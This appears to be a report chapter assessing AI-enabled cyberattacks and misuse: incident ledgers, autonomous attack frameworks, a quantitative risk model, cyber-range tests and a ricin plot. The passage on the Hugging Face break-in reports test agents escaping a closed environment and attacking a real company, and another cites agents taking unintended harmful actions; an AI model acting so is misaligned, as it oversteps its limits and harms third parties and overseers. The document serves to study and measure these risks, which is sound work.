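| Choosing whom to attack | The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites |
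| Exploring a network and keeping access | Scripts for these tasks were on the server, but there is no report that exploit_agent ran them unaided |
| Stealing data | Victims' data was on the server, but Google did not tie it to an attack written by exploit_agent |

Google did not say how many victims there were. The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into real organisations, but not that the autonomous part of his system got him in. He could have broken in with older methods and treated exploit_agent as an experiment. A comment in the server's configuration file described it as a "pilot". TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, therefore goes further than the evidence. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguished these cases from attacks that are autonomous at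 every stage.

How much Google changed its mind depends on what it meant in September. CyberInsider took that statement to be about systems that find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws for which no fix yet exists. If so, the statement could still be true in November, because exploit_agent works from flaws that developers have fixed but some users have not yet patched. This is easier, since the fix gives a clue to the flaw. Help Net Security quotes broader wording, under which exploit_agent is the kind of pipeline that Google had not seen ten weeks before.

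Anthropic had claimed a first a year earlier, saying that Claude had found and exploited weaknesses in live operations. The two claims are compatible because GTG-1002 still needed people to make several decisions in each attack. Both claims cover only attacks that somebody has noticed.

A case from July 2026 shows why the launch of an autonomous attack is weak evidence of harm. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed an agent through a messaging app. The agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. It looked for targets, found attack tools and began attacks without further human help. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that these attacks failed because they couldn't get past authentication. The hacker succeeded in taking data only when he attacked by hand.

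### ARTEX and other frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later attackers could download one. Security professionals use such software for penetration testing, in which they look for weaknesses by attacking a client's systems with permission. Open-source versions now direct a group of AI agents through much of that work, and criminals can use them to attack systems without the owner's permission.

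The FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, on November 13, 2026. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in financial services, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Help Net Security. This list does not show how many attacks succeeded or what they cost.

Google named several similar frameworks and confirmed that attackers had used two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, on live targets. One attacker ran a customised PentAGI from August to early October and probed many organisations in Asia for weaknesses. Probing can come before a break-in, but by itself is closer to a hazard than realised harm. Google also found that these frameworks give up stealth for speed. They leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, although Google expects their stealth to improve.

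*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source frameworks of this kind. Published reports link 14 of them (9%) to real attacks by 26 groups, and 7 to confirmed breaches. The true figures are probably higher, because a security team may not be able to tell which framework an intruder used.

### A public ledger of 289 attacks

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, also built *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It had 289 entries on November 17, 2026. Each entry covers one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described.

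| Year | Reports | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

At the 2026 rate, the full year would bring about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as 2025. Most of the growth came from reports of attacks in which AI did more than assist, which rose from 13 to 79. Reports of AI as an assistant rose from 67 to 98. Of all 289 entries, AI ran the attack on its own in 25, ran it partly on its own in 67 and assisted a person in 197.

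The ledger counts a broad range of incidents as cyberattacks. All five entries for 2023 and ten of the 27 for 2024 involve cloned voices or fabricated faces. They include a fake kidnapping call and a fraud carried out through a fabricated video meeting, which are closer to the deepfake scams in the incident databases than to computer intrusions. At least four of the ten 2024 entries were only attempts, including one that used a cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore partly means comparing different kinds of crime.

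Miessler grades each entry by the evidence that attackers used AI. An entry is *confirmed* if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that they did and has evidence such as telemetry or recovered prompts. It is *strong* if a credible firm infers AI use from traces such as code comments that look machine-written. It is *suspected* if it rests on thin or second-hand evidence, or on the attacker's own claim. The ledger has 146 confirmed entries, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

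These grades concern only the use of AI. A confirmed entry may describe an attack that failed, or one that would have worked just as well without a model. An entry can also be confirmed without a second independent publisher. Only 57 of the 289 entries, about 20%, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. At least 89 confirmed entries lack a second independent publisher, since no more than 57 can have one.

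It may be impossible for a second publisher to confirm many attacks, because only the AI company has the conversation records. That is a good reason not to dismiss single-source reports, but it means the count depends on what a few companies choose to investigate and release. The ledger has five entries for February 2024, all for groups that used ChatGPT. A single disclosure from a large AI company can produce a cluster like that.

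The entries for recent months are probably incomplete, since companies often publish long after an attack. The cases Anthropic published in September 2026 go back to December 2025. Journalists and security firms also have more reason to write about an autonomous attack than about a phishing email, so the jump from 16% to 45% may be larger than the real change in what attackers do. Publicity alone is unlikely to explain the jump, though, because AI companies, incident responders and the FBI all describe the same shift.

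John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker can now be assumed to use AI in some way. If he is right, the 289 listed attacks are a tiny part of the total, and the label "AI-assisted" no longer distinguishes one cyberattack from another. It would then be more useful to record how much of each attack the AI ran and its outcome.

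### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. ExtraHop's *AI cyberattacks in 2026* reports that Hugging Face had to replace credentials across its platform but found no tampering with its public models.

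This harm occurred without a malicious user, so searching customer accounts for criminals would not have found it. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has listed 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version.

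### Recorded losses

Stolen data is much better documented in these cases than financial loss:

| Case | Money | Data or victims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | No figure | Up to four successful break-ins | AI Incident Database |
| GTG-20006 | No figure | Over 300,000 identity records; registry data on over 500,000 companies | Anthropic |
| GTG-50014 | No total | Over a terabyte from one company; data from thousands of another's customers | Anthropic |
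| GTG-50020 | $1.5–2.5 million sought | About 26 gigabytes | Anthropic |
| GTG-50029 | No figure | About 140,000 records | Anthropic |
| Theft of AI services | Up to $1 million for one victim | Several organisations | Help Net Security |
| Six-hour credential theft | No figure | Thousands of credentials | Help Net Security |
| Attacks on PaperCut print servers | No figure | Hundreds of organisations | TechRadar |

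The PaperCut campaign began four days after two flaws in the software were disclosed. TechRadar reports that the attacker probably used AI to build the attack and choose targets, so AI's role is less certain than in the Anthropic cases.

None of the published accounts of these cases mentions a death or a loss in the billions. The largest actual loss with a dollar figure is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The $2.5 million is what an extortionist hoped to get. The FBI's figure of $893 million for complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 is the total for more than 22,000 complaints, mostly about fraud.

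The true costs must be higher than those in the table. Companies have to investigate break-ins, replace credentials and deal with customers whose card details are for sale, and few publish what they spend on this. The harm from espionage is even harder to price. Nobody can put a dollar value on a wartime enemy obtaining a drone's vision software, and if the software ever contributed to deaths, incident databases would be unlikely to record the connection.

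Disruption is similarly hard to find in the accounts. The replacement of credentials at Hugging Face is the clearest example, because the company's partners had to reconnect their own systems. If the ShinyHunters affiliates really could control home chargers, they had a way to cause physical disruption, but Anthropic doesn't report that they used it. (Estimates of what a much larger attack might cost come in the next chapter.)

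### Old methods at higher speed

Google's analysts say that attackers still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but AI lets them do it faster and against more targets. CyberInsider reports the same judgement about the six-hour credential theft, in which the agents used known techniques with new speed and independence. The Anthropic cases mostly fit this pattern. The ShinyHunters affiliates began most of their break-ins with compromised credentials, and GTG-20006 relied on phishing.

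The best evidence against this view comes from the search for new flaws. Anthropic reports that GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, ran agents around the clock to examine security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory. GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Skilled hackers have always looked for new flaws, but few small teams could previously find a dozen candidates in a month.

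Google counted an average of 8 zero-days exploited per month in 2025 and 11 per month in 2026, including 22 in August alone. Without August, the 2026 average would be roughly 9 or 10, not far above the 2025 average. The increase may reflect attackers' use of AI, but the August count could be chance, and a rise could also come from better detection or from hackers who found the flaws without AI.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but Cisco Talos found that attackers' existing skill has a large effect on what they can do with AI. Novices could build malicious tools with limited capability and success, while advanced users achieved far more.

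The people in Anthropic's own cases fit the Talos finding better than Anthropic's slogan. GTG-20006 seems to be part of a state espionage operation. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. One of the GTG-10007 students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The lone hacktivist comes closest to a counterexample, but he built his own scanning tool and managed a team of agents, which doesn't sound like the work of a beginner. These cases support the view that AI lets a few skilled people do the work of many.

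That distinction may matter less for expected damage than it seems. An attacker who works ten times faster can make ten times as many attempts, and total damage would rise tenfold if the chance of success and the damage per success stayed the same. Speed can also raise the chance of success. A company that takes a week to install updates would have been too late for the PaperCut campaign, and when an attacker gets from a stolen token to full control in three hours, there is little time for anyone to notice.

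More attempts of the same size would produce many more million-dollar losses, but a single billion-dollar loss would also require more damage per successful attack. In these cases, the likeliest way to cause that damage is through a shared supplier, since one break-in at a supplier exposed thousands of customers. Criminals knew the value of such suppliers before language models existed, but AI adds the capacity to go through all those customers' data before the supplier shuts the intruder out.

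## Modelled cyber catastrophes

NotPetya, the usual benchmark for a cyber catastrophe, involved no language model. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid this malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself through company networks around the world and left their data unrecoverable. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The drug maker Merck lost $870 million, the most of any company the article lists.

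NotPetya, a single operation, caused ten times the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It began at a shared supplier, as did several of the worst intrusions of 2026. Those intruders mostly stole data, whereas NotPetya destroyed it and spread without anyone having to attack each victim individually.

### An attack on the payments system

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a far larger event, in which attackers disrupt a major financial payments system and harm businesses worldwide. They measured the loss in gross domestic product (GDP) across 107 countries, which Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) reports as $3.5 trillion over five years. Infosecurity Magazine reports a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most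 extreme. The researchers put the probability at about 3.3%, or once in 30 years, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

If the chance is 3.3% (about 1 in 30) in each year, the expected loss is $3.5 trillion ÷ 30, or about $117 billion a year. No attack of this kind has happened, so nobody can check that probability against the historical record. If it were 1 in 300, the expected loss would be about $12 billion a year.

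The Lloyd's scenario is 350 times as costly as NotPetya, partly because the two losses are measured differently. The scenario counts five years of lost GDP, including knock-on effects, while the NotPetya figure adds up companies' costs. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a market for cyber insurance, although it says insurance would cover only a small part of the loss. Cyber premiums came to about $9.2 billion in 2022.

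To estimate what AI adds to the risk, a modeller has to describe particular attackers and estimate how much better they would do with AI. Neither NotPetya nor the Lloyd's figure shows this difference.

### Nine attacks, four factors

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled the risk from AI misuse in nine kinds of cyberattack. The team, led by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, sorted attackers on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

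| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | One amateur | Smaller firms, regional banks | Diverts payment of a genuine invoice |
| Data breach | One to three people | Clinics, banks, law firms, schools | Buys passwords, steals data, demands money |
| Sale of access | One to three people | Small and medium firms | Steals logins and sells them to other criminals |
| Denial of service | About ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Floods a service with traffic |
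| Ransomware, smaller firms | About ten professionals | Firms with 75–250 employees | Steals and encrypts data |
| Ransomware, large firms | About ten professionals | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Steals and encrypts data |
| Small infrastructure | A leading cyber-capable institution | Electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Cuts power in several counties |
| Large infrastructure | A leading cyber-capable institution | Electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Cuts power to about 1 million customers |
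| Espionage | A leading state's top cyber unit | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Steals designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Only the large infrastructure scenario involves a single attack meant to cause billions of dollars in direct losses. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that already happen often and dropped ones they considered unrealistic. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, which partly explains why most of their results show uplift.

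Each model uses the earlier formula for expected annual damage but splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, which gives four factors. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues measure damage only in money, though they note that attacks on infrastructure can also kill.

The models split an attack's chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving to other machines and taking data out. They include a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail, and they don't allow for partial success at a step.

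Before adding AI, the team estimated a baseline for each scenario from police, industry and press data, mostly from the two or three years before attackers used AI widely. An expert reviewed each baseline.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench draws on real flaws reported to companies that pay rewards for them. The researchers ranked the Cybench tasks by difficulty, using the time the fastest human team had needed for each. They had language models rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and an expert checked a sample.

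They then asked experts to suppose that attackers have an AI system that can solve this task and every easier one. The experts estimated how many groups would then attempt the attack, or how likely those groups would be to succeed at this step. Repeating the question for harder tasks produces estimates for AI systems that don't exist yet.

To place a real system on this ladder, Murray and colleagues had to convert uneven results into a single rank. OpenAI's Codex tool, running the o3 model, had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had solved two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

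They call the procedure imperfect, but the step from a benchmark score to the number of ransomware groups or the size of a ransom is weaker. That step relies on judgement because no data connect the score with either. Neither benchmark tests negotiation or other ways of manipulating people.

The judgement came from nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached. For each factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. The process required 50 sets of estimates from each expert for one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms.

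For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert checked all the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario so that the team could compare the two groups.

### Ransomware against smaller firms

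The attackers in this scenario are affiliates, groups that use ransomware from a larger criminal operator and share the proceeds with it. They get in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copy the firm's data, encrypt it and demand payment.

Murray and colleagues start from about 700 affiliates and assume that 200 are groups of around ten people. They assume that 40% of these groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 9 groups (200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29), which they round to 10. Their plausible range is 1 to 40.

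The estimate of 200 attempts per group a year draws on three figures: 150 from the staff time available, 350 from data on successful attacks, and 400 from the steady income a group would need. Records of failed attacks barely exist, so the two higher figures assume a success rate of about 10%. The estimates for the number of attempts and the chance of success are therefore not independent.

The nine steps that can fail have these baseline chances:

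- getting in, 60%
- running malicious code, 50%
- gaining higher privileges, 70%
- exploring the network, 85%
- moving to other machines, 65%
- collecting data, 90%
- keeping control of the malware, 90%
- getting the data out, 85%
- encrypting the firm's systems, 80%

Together these give 6.4%. A successful attack costs the firm about $650,000 in recovery, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. The total is roughly $0.8 million. The baseline is therefore:

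*10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year*

That corresponds to 128 successful attacks. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the implied ransom income up to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

The paper also lists the simulated experts' estimates for attackers with AI. One column below is for the best AI of October 2025, and the other is for an AI that can reliably solve all the benchmark tasks. The bottom row is the product of the most likely values, as in the baseline.

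| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

With the AI of October 2025, the product of the factors is two and a half times the baseline, though no single factor doubles. The chance of success rises most, because small gains at several steps compound. For instance, the chance of getting in rises from 60% to 66%, and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 61%.

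These products illustrate the mechanism but aren't the paper's own totals. Murray and colleagues consider it statistically unsound to combine most likely values, so they drew values at random from the estimated ranges 100,000 times and multiplied each set. The most likely total is $103 million with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with AI that solves all the tasks. The $103 million can't be compared with the baseline's $102 million to measure AI's effect, because the first figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a simple product.

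The distribution is wide, with 90% of the draws falling between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year for the AI of October 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion for the stronger AI. Even the $2.9 billion would come from many separate attacks, so it wouldn't meet California's threshold of $1 billion in a single incident.

### Where human and simulated experts disagree

The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were much lower, in places by up to 70%. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk, and the two sets of results could differ by more than a factor of ten.

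The human estimates were also so skewed that their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution. In an invented example, eight equally likely totals are $50, $60, $80, $100, $120, $150, $200 and $2,000 million. The middle four run from $80 million to $150 million, but the mean is $345 million because of the last value alone. A decision based on the mean would therefore depend heavily on how seriously one takes the most worried estimates. (The mathematics of such heavy tails has its place in a later chapter.)

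The experts disagreed about how many new groups AI would bring into ransomware and how much it would increase the number of attempted attacks. Some thought that few new groups would appear, because the main obstacle for a newcomer is getting accepted by a ransomware operator. LockBit, one such operator, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can obtain. Some expected more attempts because AI saves hours of technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the police attention that more attacks bring.

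They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would get more money out of victims. Larger demands can put a small company out of business instead of bringing in more money. But an attacker who threatened to harm a hospital's patients might be able to demand far more than today's gangs do.

It is not yet clear whether the human or the simulated estimates are more accurate. Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of the nine models. The human estimates also have faults. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

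### What drives the increase

The AI available in October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage from phishing by amateurs rose most, because the simulated experts rated existing models as already good at researching targets and writing personalised emails. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of them. AI helped attackers most with getting into systems, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

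Expected damage fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave a narrower range where the baseline had a long tail of high values. This lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same.

They expected the AI of 2025 to give little help with sophisticated attacks on the large electricity company. They thought that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks could probably also exploit real systems, so most of the increase in that scenario comes when AI reaches that level. A modest improvement in AI could therefore matter more for infrastructure than several earlier improvements.

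Murray and colleagues say their results "should not be interpreted as a forecast or a prediction of real risk levels" and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their models leave out any response from defenders, which makes the estimates too high if companies also use AI to protect themselves. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Other limits could make the estimates too low, since the models cover only known types of attack and the nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.

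### Range tests and OpenAI's Critical rating

The benchmarks in these models test separate skills, but a serious intrusion requires an attacker to chain many steps together. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, has built cyber ranges to test whether they can do this. These are simulated networks that an AI model can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

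Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to clear both of the institute's ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but the results are much firmer evidence that a model can finish at all.

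Results like these could improve risk models because a range with several connected machines directly tests a model's ability to move between them. Murray and colleagues found that neither of their benchmarks was a good fit for that ability. However, the institute's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has gained access to them.

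If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, the attacker's chance of completing them all undetected would be 0.95^32, or about 19%. A 60% success rate on the range would then fall to about 12%. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, the success rate would fall to about 2%. These detection rates are invented, but they show how much an attacker's success could depend on detection, which the range doesn't measure.

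Even a low success rate per attempt could do harm, because an attacker who succeeds 2% of the time can try a thousand networks and get into about 20. To turn a cyber-range result into an annual rate of attacks, a modeller would need to know how many people have access to the AI, how many of them want to use it for attacks, and how often they try.

OpenAI's ratings concern better-defended targets. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it assesses dangerous abilities, sets two cyber thresholds. A model is *High* if it removes existing obstacles to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is *Critical* if it can do either of two things without human help:

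- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The framework is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above California's threshold and closer to the Lloyd's scenario.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a High-level model as a precaution. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. If the rating is right, Astra can carry out attacks on hardened systems like those the institute's ranges test on undefended ones. The rating includes no estimate of how often anyone would use Astra for such attacks.

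Murray and colleagues' models assume full access to the AI. Axios reported that OpenAI said it would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so this assumption doesn't hold for ordinary customers. It could become true if an attacker stole a tester's account, got around the safeguards or obtained an equally capable model from someone else.

### Which inputs the record can check

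The intrusions of 2025 and 2026 are the best test of how much attackers can do in a given time. Murray and colleagues assumed that an attempt takes about five person-days, so a group with six members working on attacks could make six attempts a week. They halved that rate to allow for coordination, which gives their figure of 150 attempts a year.

Attackers using AI have since gone from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If an average attempt took one person-day instead of five, the same calculation would give 15 attempts a week, or 780 a year. The simulated experts' 95th percentile was 712 a year, even for AI that solves every benchmark task. The record therefore gives some reason to think that the simulated experts underestimated how much AI increases the number of attempts, although published cases tend to be the remarkable ones, and AI may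 not speed up choosing victims or negotiating with them much.

The number of attackers is harder to check. AI companies and security firms can count the groups they identify, but they may track several groups under one name, and many groups go unnoticed. The rise in public reports since 2025 could reflect more attackers, more activity by each attacker or better reporting.

Calculating a success rate requires a count of failed attempts, which published reports seldom give. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is an exception. It reports up to four break-ins among about 30 targets, or at most about 13%. That was a state-sponsored spying campaign, so it can't confirm or refute a 6.4% success rate for ransomware gangs. AI companies could help most here, because their records also include failed attempts. If they published how many targets each group tried and how many it broke into, modellers could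 replace some of their guesses with data.

Modellers of attacks on infrastructure have only older cases to work from, such as the 2022 attack on Ukraine's power grid with the Industroyer2 malware. No public account describes an attack in which AI helped cut off a region's electricity or stop a payments system. Murray and colleagues point out that when a type of attack has never happened, the baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero, so the modeller has to choose an absolute number without historical data.

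Systemic damage is also hard to capture in models that use an estimate of the typical loss per attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. At the baseline rate of $102 million a year, ransomware against smaller firms would take about a century to do as much damage as the single NotPetya attack.

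## The Gujarat ricin plot and other attack plans that used chatbots

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accuse of planning mass poisonings for Islamic State using ricin, a toxin found in castor beans. The doctor reportedly used a chatbot for some of his research, so the case gives some idea of what AI adds to a real plot. Police arrested him before the poison harmed anyone, so the plot counts as a hazard.

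### The case against the doctor

Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed's car near a toll plaza on November 8. Hindustan Times' *Gujarat ATS uncovers ricin-making setup in Hyderabad linked to ISKP terror plot* reports that officers found three pistols, about 30 cartridges and nearly four litres of castor oil. Saiyed, 35, lived in Hyderabad and had a medical degree from China. Information on his phone led police to two other men, aged 20 and 23, the same day. Officers also raided Saiyed's home and said they found materials and equipment for making ricin there.

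Police say the three men took instructions over Telegram from a handler known as Abu Khadija, whom police link to Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The men allegedly scouted the office of a Hindu nationalist organisation in Lucknow and markets in Delhi and Ahmedabad on his orders. The accused told officers that he sent weapons over the Pakistani border by drone.

India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges against all three men in May. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports the agency's allegations that the handler promised to make Saiyed the leader of Islamic State in South Asia, and that Saiyed turned his home into a secret laboratory. The other two allegedly collected money and weapons from a hiding place in Rajasthan and left them in Gujarat for him to pick up. Hindustan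 Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* reports that investigators were still examining the seized materials when they filed the charges.

In the latest reported step in the case, a special court refused Saiyed bail in August 2026. The judge, H. R. Raval, reasoned that a doctor must know how dangerous ricin is, according to *અમદાવાદ*, an article in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar (Chavda, 2026). He also took the home laboratory and the unlicensed pistols as signs of malicious intent. The refusal was not a finding of guilt, because India's anti-terrorism law requires judges to refuse bail if there are reasonable grounds to believe the accusations, even before a trial has tested the evidence.

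### How far the ricin had got

In the first days of the case, a police officer said Saiyed had allegedly been producing ricin "in large quantities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Terror Plot Foiled in Gujarat*. *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, an analysis by the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank in New Delhi, calls the arrest India's first confirmed seizure of ricin intended for an attack. However, Alexe's *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026) summarises an assessment by Indago Technologies in which investigators concluded that Saiyed had not yet isolated the toxin.

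| Account | Found in the car, besides weapons | State of the ricin |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer, quoted by Asianet Newsable | 4 kg of castor-bean mash | Production in large quantities |
| MP-IDSA | Nearly 4 kg of castor-bean mash | A confirmed seizure |
| NIA charges, reported by Hindustan Times | Four litres of castor oil | A home laboratory for preparing it |
| Indago, summarised by Alexe | Not given | Not yet isolated |

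The mash is a raw material for ricin, whereas anyone can buy castor oil. The prosecutor at the bail hearing also spoke of oil, so the early mention of mash may have been a mistake. Neither of the Hindustan Times articles on the charges mentions finished ricin. Indago's version therefore fits the later accounts best, although only the forensic results can show whether it is correct.

All the accounts that list the weapons describe the same pistols and ammunition. If Indago is right, Saiyed could have shot people on the day of his arrest but could not have poisoned anyone with ricin.

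### What the chatbot could have added

According to Alexe, Indago assesses that Saiyed used search engines and at least one publicly available chatbot, which Alexe does not name, to research chemicals and possible suppliers. The newspaper reports on the charges and the bail hearing do not mention a chatbot. Indago could still be right, because prosecutors can prove a conspiracy without showing how a suspect did his research. But the claim that he used a chatbot rests on one company's assessment, and no conversations have been published to show what he asked or what answers he got.

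The handler's contribution is much clearer than the chatbot's. If the allegations are true, he supplied the weapons, chose the places to scout and offered Saiyed a reason to take part, none of which a chatbot does by answering questions about suppliers. The prosecutor said that Saiyed had travelled to Gujarat to collect 100,000 rupees, a little over $1,000.

Saiyed's medical degree would have taught him how toxins affect the body and how to read scientific literature, but it would not have made him a chemist. A chatbot could have helped with questions outside his training. He could also have looked those up with a search engine, so the chatbot may have saved him some hours or given him an answer he would not have found otherwise. He hardly needed AI to find the raw material, since castor plants are widely grown in India.

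German police arrested an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and he had already made a small amount of crude ricin. Saiyed had a medical degree, a handler and a chatbot, but had apparently made none. Two cases are too few to measure uplift, and Saiyed might have got further if police had stopped him later. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think the chatbot got him past a step at which earlier plotters had failed.

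Alexe makes a different argument for taking the case seriously. Intelligence agencies have traditionally looked for visible signs of a weapons plot, such as unusual purchases or suspicious laboratory work. If plotters do their early research in private conversations with a chatbot, agencies may notice them later. This is plausible for models that run on a plotter's own computer, but a company that runs its own chatbot may notice the user before the police do. (The next chapter covers users whom AI companies flagged in this way.)

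### More than 40 ricin plots and no mass casualties

Extremists were interested in ricin long before language models existed. MP-IDSA counts more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide between 1978 and 2025, or a little under one a year, and none caused mass casualties. So a ricin plot in 2025 is not by itself a sign that AI has made such plots more common.

The best-known ricin case is the murder of Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident, in London in 1978. In the United States, members of the Minnesota Patriots Council, an anti-government group, were convicted in 1995 over a plan to kill law enforcement officials. In 2013, two people sent letters containing ricin to President Barack Obama and other officials. German police stopped a suspected plot involving ricin and cyanide in 2023.

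MP-IDSA attributes the lack of mass casualties to plotters' crude preparations, which contained little active toxin. Turning ricin into a weapon that could kill a crowd takes expertise and specialised facilities that terrorist groups don't have. The institute thinks ricin attracts these groups mainly because of its reputation, since even a failed plot spreads fear. But it says an individual scientist or doctor with access to the right facilities could develop the toxin. Saiyed was a doctor, but he allegedly worked at home.

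Many of the 40 incidents were not attempts to kill a crowd. Markov's killers targeted one man and succeeded, and the people who posted letters were aiming at named officials. The number of serious attempts at mass murder with ricin must be smaller than 40, perhaps much smaller, so the record of failure is weaker evidence that the next attempt will fail.

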